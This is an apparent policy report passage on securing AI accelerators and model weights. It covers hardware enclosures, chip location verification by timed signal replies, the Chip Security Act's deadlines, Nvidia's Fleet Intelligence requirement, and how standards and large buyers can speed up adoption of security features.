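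New software standards may make existing TEEs easier to use. The company OPAQUE has published one that ties weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used made-up attestation evidence and no real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). Thiergart and colleagues suggest another measure that doesn't need the chipmaker's help. The operator would allow only a fixed set of GPU programs, after checking that none of them can leak the weights, either alone or in combination. This makes the software more complicated and would be hard for developers who change their programs every day.

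### Is the saved time worth the extra work?

For a large cluster, much of the work moves from the chip designer to the data centre. Suppose an operator wants to replace all 100,000 network cards in a cluster of 12,500 servers, each with eight GPUs and eight cards. If each server takes a technician two hours, a team of 50 working eight-hour days needs about two months, and each server is out of use during its replacement. The operator could avoid most of this work and downtime by fitting the cards when it builds the cluster.

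Repairs then continue for years. If every server has a seal, someone has to check and replace the seals on the 8–21 servers that a cluster of this size might repair each day. A cheat could also tamper with a server while pretending to repair it. This is why Petrie and Aarne want a procedure for supervised maintenance. In an agreement between rival states, foreign inspectors might have to be on site almost all the time.

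Retrofitting old machines also becomes less useful as the fleet grows. At current growth rates, today's machines would provide only about 15% of the fleet's computing power after two years. Most of the benefit from a retrofittable part would come from fitting it to new servers as they are built. Like a companion chip, the part doesn't depend on the accelerator's design schedule, but its designers have to keep up with new server layouts, cooling systems and network speeds, perhaps every year.

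An enclosure around accelerators that already have confidential computing may be the most useful addition for protecting weights. It could supply the physical protection that RAND requires for SL4 and that Nvidia leaves out of its threat model. Developers also have their own reasons to pay for it, and Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially. An inference service could first try the enclosure on a few servers to learn how much harder it makes repairs and cooling.

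For checks between states, the gateway for outside traffic is the better place to begin. It needs devices only where the data centre connects to the outside world, so technicians don't have to open thousands of servers, and the operator can keep its existing accelerators. A trial with one inference server and a second machine to rerun its work would cost little and could start without Nvidia's permission.

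## Do laws, standards and large buyers shorten the wait?

Most protections for accelerators need the chipmaker's help, and the chipmaker may decide that the work isn't worth doing. A government can require the work by law, a standards body can specify it, and a large customer can make it a condition of an order. Location verification is a good test of this pressure because it needs little or no new silicon, so design and factory schedules can't be the main reason if it arrives late.

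### What a timed reply proves

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have found ways around the rules. Typically, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few people to track these shipments.

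Location verification lets a chip's owner show roughly where the chip is:

1. A landmark server, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took.
4. The server works out how far away the chip could be, since no signal travels faster than light.

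Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = delay in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter has registered a chip in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip is at most 500 kilometres away, or 750 kilometres if we allow for a radio link, which carries signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds by any route, so the chip is not in China.

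The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a smuggled chip in China can't appear to be in Malaysia as long as its key stays secret. A chip that really is in Malaysia can appear to be farther away, because a slow network, a roundabout cable and the time the chip takes to sign all add to the delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance. If a reply took 25 milliseconds, the check could not rule out smuggling, but it would not prove it either.

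Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, for a best possible accuracy of about 20 miles (32 kilometres). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore. By the formula above, it requires a reply within about a third of a millisecond, so the server has to be close by. Satellite positioning would be more precise outdoors, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

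### The argument over 180 days

On 15 May 2025, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The legislation would have given chipmakers 180 days after it became law to build location verification into the chips they exported. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that month that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

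Some critics called this unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. That objection would be strong if the chips needed new circuits, but James Petrie replied that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contained the key needed for location checks. Gu and colleagues' study of the H100's attestation supports him. The checks still needed firmware or software, plus the landmark servers.

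The research institute IAPS estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months and that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, according to Transformer. Engineers had already demonstrated the method on H100 servers rented from Google's cloud.

Trade associations still wanted more study, and in July 2025 they asked Congress for a full review of feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, noted that the associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first, which is impossible without deploying it. The associations had some reason for caution, because a demonstration on a few chips under cooperative conditions can't show how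 well the method will work across thousands of data centres and their firewalls. A gradual rollout would test this better than another review.

Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view in November 2026. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had reacted to the requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked. Foster sponsors the bill, so he is not neutral. But the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and by then Nvidia had already released a tool that does something similar.

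### What the bill now requires

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the bill on 8 December. The next day, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House's final version included the Act and that Congress was on course to pass the bill within days.

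The deadlines had grown much longer by June 2026, when Representative Bill Huizenga offered the Act as an addition to the defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Negotiators may have changed details since. The dates in the table assume the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026.

| Step in the June 2026 text | Deadline after the bill becomes law | Date |
|---|---|---|
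| Commerce Department reports on which mechanisms to use | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, and mechanisms required on exported chips | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| First report on stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after that assessment | End of 2030 |

On this schedule, the bill's first requirement will take effect more than two and a half years after the bill was introduced, which is about as long as critics said a new chip would take. If chipmakers had started designing better circuits for location verification in May 2025, some of those circuits might have been ready by the time the law applied.

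Even then, an exporter might comply without the chip doing anything. Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including timed replies from a landmark server, periodic inspections of the site, and a statement by a trusted company, such as an American cloud provider, that it controls the chips and can account for all of them. Commerce may set different rules for different regions and companies.

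The text requires almost no new hardware. It does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to a chip, or any feature that could hinder the chip's work, such as a kill switch (a way to disable it remotely). It does not forbid Commerce to require these things either, but a chipmaker has little reason to expect that. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are CPUs and network switches. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and enough foreign chips were available without them.

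Chipmakers also have an incentive to add the mechanisms. Commerce's report must include any recommendations for looser export rules on chips that carry them, and CNAS proposed a similar bargain in 2024. Access to another market could be worth far more to a chipmaker than the mechanism costs.

Supporters of tighter controls have complained about the wording too. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal background, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. She objected that inspections were optional and only "periodic", so smugglers could prepare for them, whereas nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. She also objected to the one-year deadline, which she suspected industry pressure had lengthened. The March version required Commerce to mandate reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version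 requires this only as far as Commerce's own report recommends.

### Nvidia sets its own condition

On 30 November 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. The tool lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. News outlets reported the requirement the next day, including IANS in *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

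Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool infers a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool is free for customers (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips across several data centres. At the time, the company confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether this could stop smuggling.

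Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs by the end of November 2026. If the world's AI computing power grew at its latest rate during the year and Nvidia kept its two-thirds share, the company's installed chips were equal to roughly 24 million H100s by then. Even if each GPU the tool covered did the work of two and a half H100s, together they made up only about 1% of that computing power. The mechanism had therefore reached stage four, in which some operators use it. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement to take effect, according to Voltgrid News.

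Nvidia can enforce a condition like this more easily than most governments can. Microsoft got TPMs into nearly all new PCs because manufacturers needed Windows, and neoclouds need Nvidia's chips at least as much. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly also have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). A shell company could accept the condition, ship its chips to China and stop reporting, but it would then have trouble buying more under the same name.

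One weakness of the arrangement is Nvidia's conflict of interest in looking for missing chips. The company earns money from every chip it sells, including those that a customer later smuggles.

### How much would location checks catch?

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most careful assessment of location verification so far. CSET judged methods by whether an outsider can verify the result, how accurate and secure the method is, and how easily someone can repeat it. Timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases, ranked highest, ahead of inventory software, video inspections and schemes in which owners mail chips in for checking.

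CSET concluded that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help BIS by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. But CSET also found significant shortcomings that limit the system's net value, and thought others had paid too little attention to these shortcomings.

The landmark servers themselves are cheap. IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over a million exported accelerators, that is at most $12.50 per chip per year. These figures exclude inspectors, who could easily cost more than the servers.

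Suppose a million exported chips are expected to reply every day, and 1% are silent at any time for innocent reasons such as repairs or network faults, which makes 10,000 silent chips. If smugglers have taken another 1,000, only one in eleven silent chips was smuggled. BIS can't visit them all, but it can look for patterns. A thousand chips from one shipment that go silent in the same week are much more suspicious than a thousand scattered over many data centres.

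Smugglers have other ways around the checks. They can disconnect a chip, leaving inspectors with only its last known location. If they extract a chip's secret key, a small computer in Malaysia can answer for that chip while it is in China, and the timing will look right. Researchers have extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors, though a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip unless the flaw exposed many keys at once. A Chinese company can also rent chips that never leave Malaysia. Location checks can't detect this, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a separate rule to address remote access.

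The privacy objection depends on how the system works. A timed reply reveals an approximate distance and nothing about the data on the chip. A tool that also collects information about servers reveals more. A complete record of locations would show rivals and foreign governments how much computing power each company has and where. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, which would also reduce Nvidia's conflict of interest. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce must allow for countries whose laws restrict data exports.

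Foreign buyers may distrust the chips anyway. After the bill was introduced, Chinese authorities publicly questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia responded that they had no kill switches or back doors. Opponents of the bill fear that other governments will buy from Huawei instead. Few could do so now, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones are less capable. The risk will grow if Huawei catches up, which is presumably why the bill has a waiver. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. Buyers worried about kill switches would have a much better reason to object to that bill.

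### How much of the delay was technical?

The dates suggest that engineering explains less than half of the delay. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence about seven months after the bill was introduced, close to the six months IAPS estimated for a rollout. Almost another year passed before the company said it would require anyone to use the tool. Nvidia's chips had contained the necessary keys since 2022, so the company could have started much earlier.

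Two people told Reuters in May 2025 that Alphabet already tracked the location of its own TPUs to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This suggests that an owner that wants this protection can build it. Alphabet's task was easier, though, because it had no reason to defeat the tracking in its own data centres.

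Nvidia has not shown that Fleet Intelligence works against a customer who is trying to fool it, and no trustworthy global network of landmark servers exists yet. This technical work takes time, but a chipmaker that expected to need it could have begun testing in 2022. Most of the reasons for waiting were commercial. Location checks bring Nvidia little revenue and may frighten foreign customers.

Government demand was also uncertain. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. US policy has moved in both directions since 2025. Washington now lets China buy H200s case by case, while another bill attached to the defence bill would ban sales of the newer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. A company that built location checks in 2025 might have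 found a year later that nobody required them.

The threat of a law seems to have sped things up before anything became law. Nvidia's two main announcements both came near the end of the year, when Congress settles the defence bill. The second came three days before a Senate hearing on export controls, and in it Nvidia said it wanted to work with Congress on smuggling. The company might have introduced the tool without the bill, but given the timing, it is hard to believe the bill had no effect.

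The result doesn't carry over easily to other mechanisms, because Congress was asking for something existing chips could do. A one-year deadline for encrypted links between accelerators, or for a tamper-resistant enclosure, would leave too little time to design the hardware, and lawmakers would have to extend the deadline or accept something weaker.

### Which standards bind anyone?

A standard can help with slower changes by giving chipmakers years of notice about what customers will want. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5, written for the SL5 Task Force, tries to do this. It lists the needs that companies must start planning for years ahead if they want SL5 protection in 2028 or 2029, and it tells buyers to approach chipmakers during the architecture phase.

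That leaves very little time. If a major change takes three years, architects had to start by January 2026 for a chip due in January 2029, and they have until the end of 2026 to start on one due at the end of 2029. For most accelerators going on sale in 2028, it is probably too late for a buyer to add a mechanism that affects the memory and the links. Companies that design their own chips have a little longer. OpenAI, for example, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months.

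The SL5 draft has no legal force, and neither does draft SP 800-239 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The S.O.L.I.D. requirements are also voluntary. They come from the Open Compute Project, an industry group in which data-centre operators and manufacturers agree on shared hardware specifications.

| Document or rule | Whom it bound in early December 2026 | What could give it more force |
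|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft standard | Nobody | A developer writes it into its chip orders |
| NIST draft SP 800-239 | Nobody | NIST finishes it, and a law, agency or contract requires it |
| Open Compute Project's S.O.L.I.D. | Only companies that have agreed to it | Large data-centre operators refuse hardware that doesn't comply |
| Chip Security Act | Nobody yet | The president signs it, and Commerce issues a final rule |
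| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence condition | Neoclouds outside the United States, from a date Nvidia hasn't given | Nvidia extends it to other customers |

Voluntary guidance has become compulsory before. In June 2015, NIST published SP 800-171, a set of rules for companies that hold sensitive government information. The US Defense Department then put the rules into its contracts and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to follow them. That deadline came two and a half years after publication, even though the rules mostly concerned ordinary computer systems. The government was using its power as a customer, so companies could avoid the rules by not selling to the Pentagon.

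Agreeing on a standard doesn't guarantee speed either, because companies still have to finish implementing it. About three years after Intel and AMD published their designs for TDISP, Nvidia's recommended container setup still didn't use it. TDISP may well have saved time, though, since each pair of companies would otherwise have needed its own solution.

### What a large order can buy

A single large AI developer could pay for a security feature and let other buyers have it free. If it orders a million accelerators at $30,000 each and offers 1% extra for the feature, the chipmaker receives another $300 million. That is six times the $50 million assumed earlier for adapting an existing design, and enough to also cover a reasonable allowance for the risk of delay.

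Orders of this size exist; Anthropic, for example, has committed to more than a million TPUs. Contracts for chips are normally confidential, so a developer could have demanded security features without outsiders knowing. The best public examples of buyers making such demands are the customer whose request reportedly started Nvidia's work on confidential computing, and Apple, which held Google's cloud to Apple's security rules. Both asked for something the supplier could build or already had in part.

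Buyers have less power to demand security features when chips are scarce. A chipmaker that can sell everything it makes may prefer customers who don't ask for these features, particularly if they use memory or engineers that it needs elsewhere. A developer that depends on one supplier can't credibly threaten to leave. Using several suppliers makes the threat more believable, but it also gives the developer more kinds of hardware to protect.

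The timing of a purchase matters at least as much as the amount spent. A buyer has the most influence just before it signs, but if the chips are already in production, it can get firmware, support and perhaps a sealed enclosure, but not new circuits. A five-year commitment covers chips that don't exist yet, so the buyer can ask for changes while engineers can still make them.

A large buyer should also require working software in its contract. The H100's circuits for confidential computing arrived well before the software, so the chip would have met a contract that merely required the feature "in hardware" from the start. A better contract would withhold part of the payment until an independent tester confirmed that released software could protect a training job across a stated number of servers, with no more than a stated loss of speed. For a large cluster, the test would have to include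 direct transfers between GPUs and network cards.

Several developers could write the same security requirements into their orders, using either the SL5 draft or the Open Compute Project's requirements. The chipmaker would then have one specification to meet, and each buyer would pay a smaller share of the design cost. Although the developers compete, they would all benefit if the next generation of accelerators were harder to steal from.
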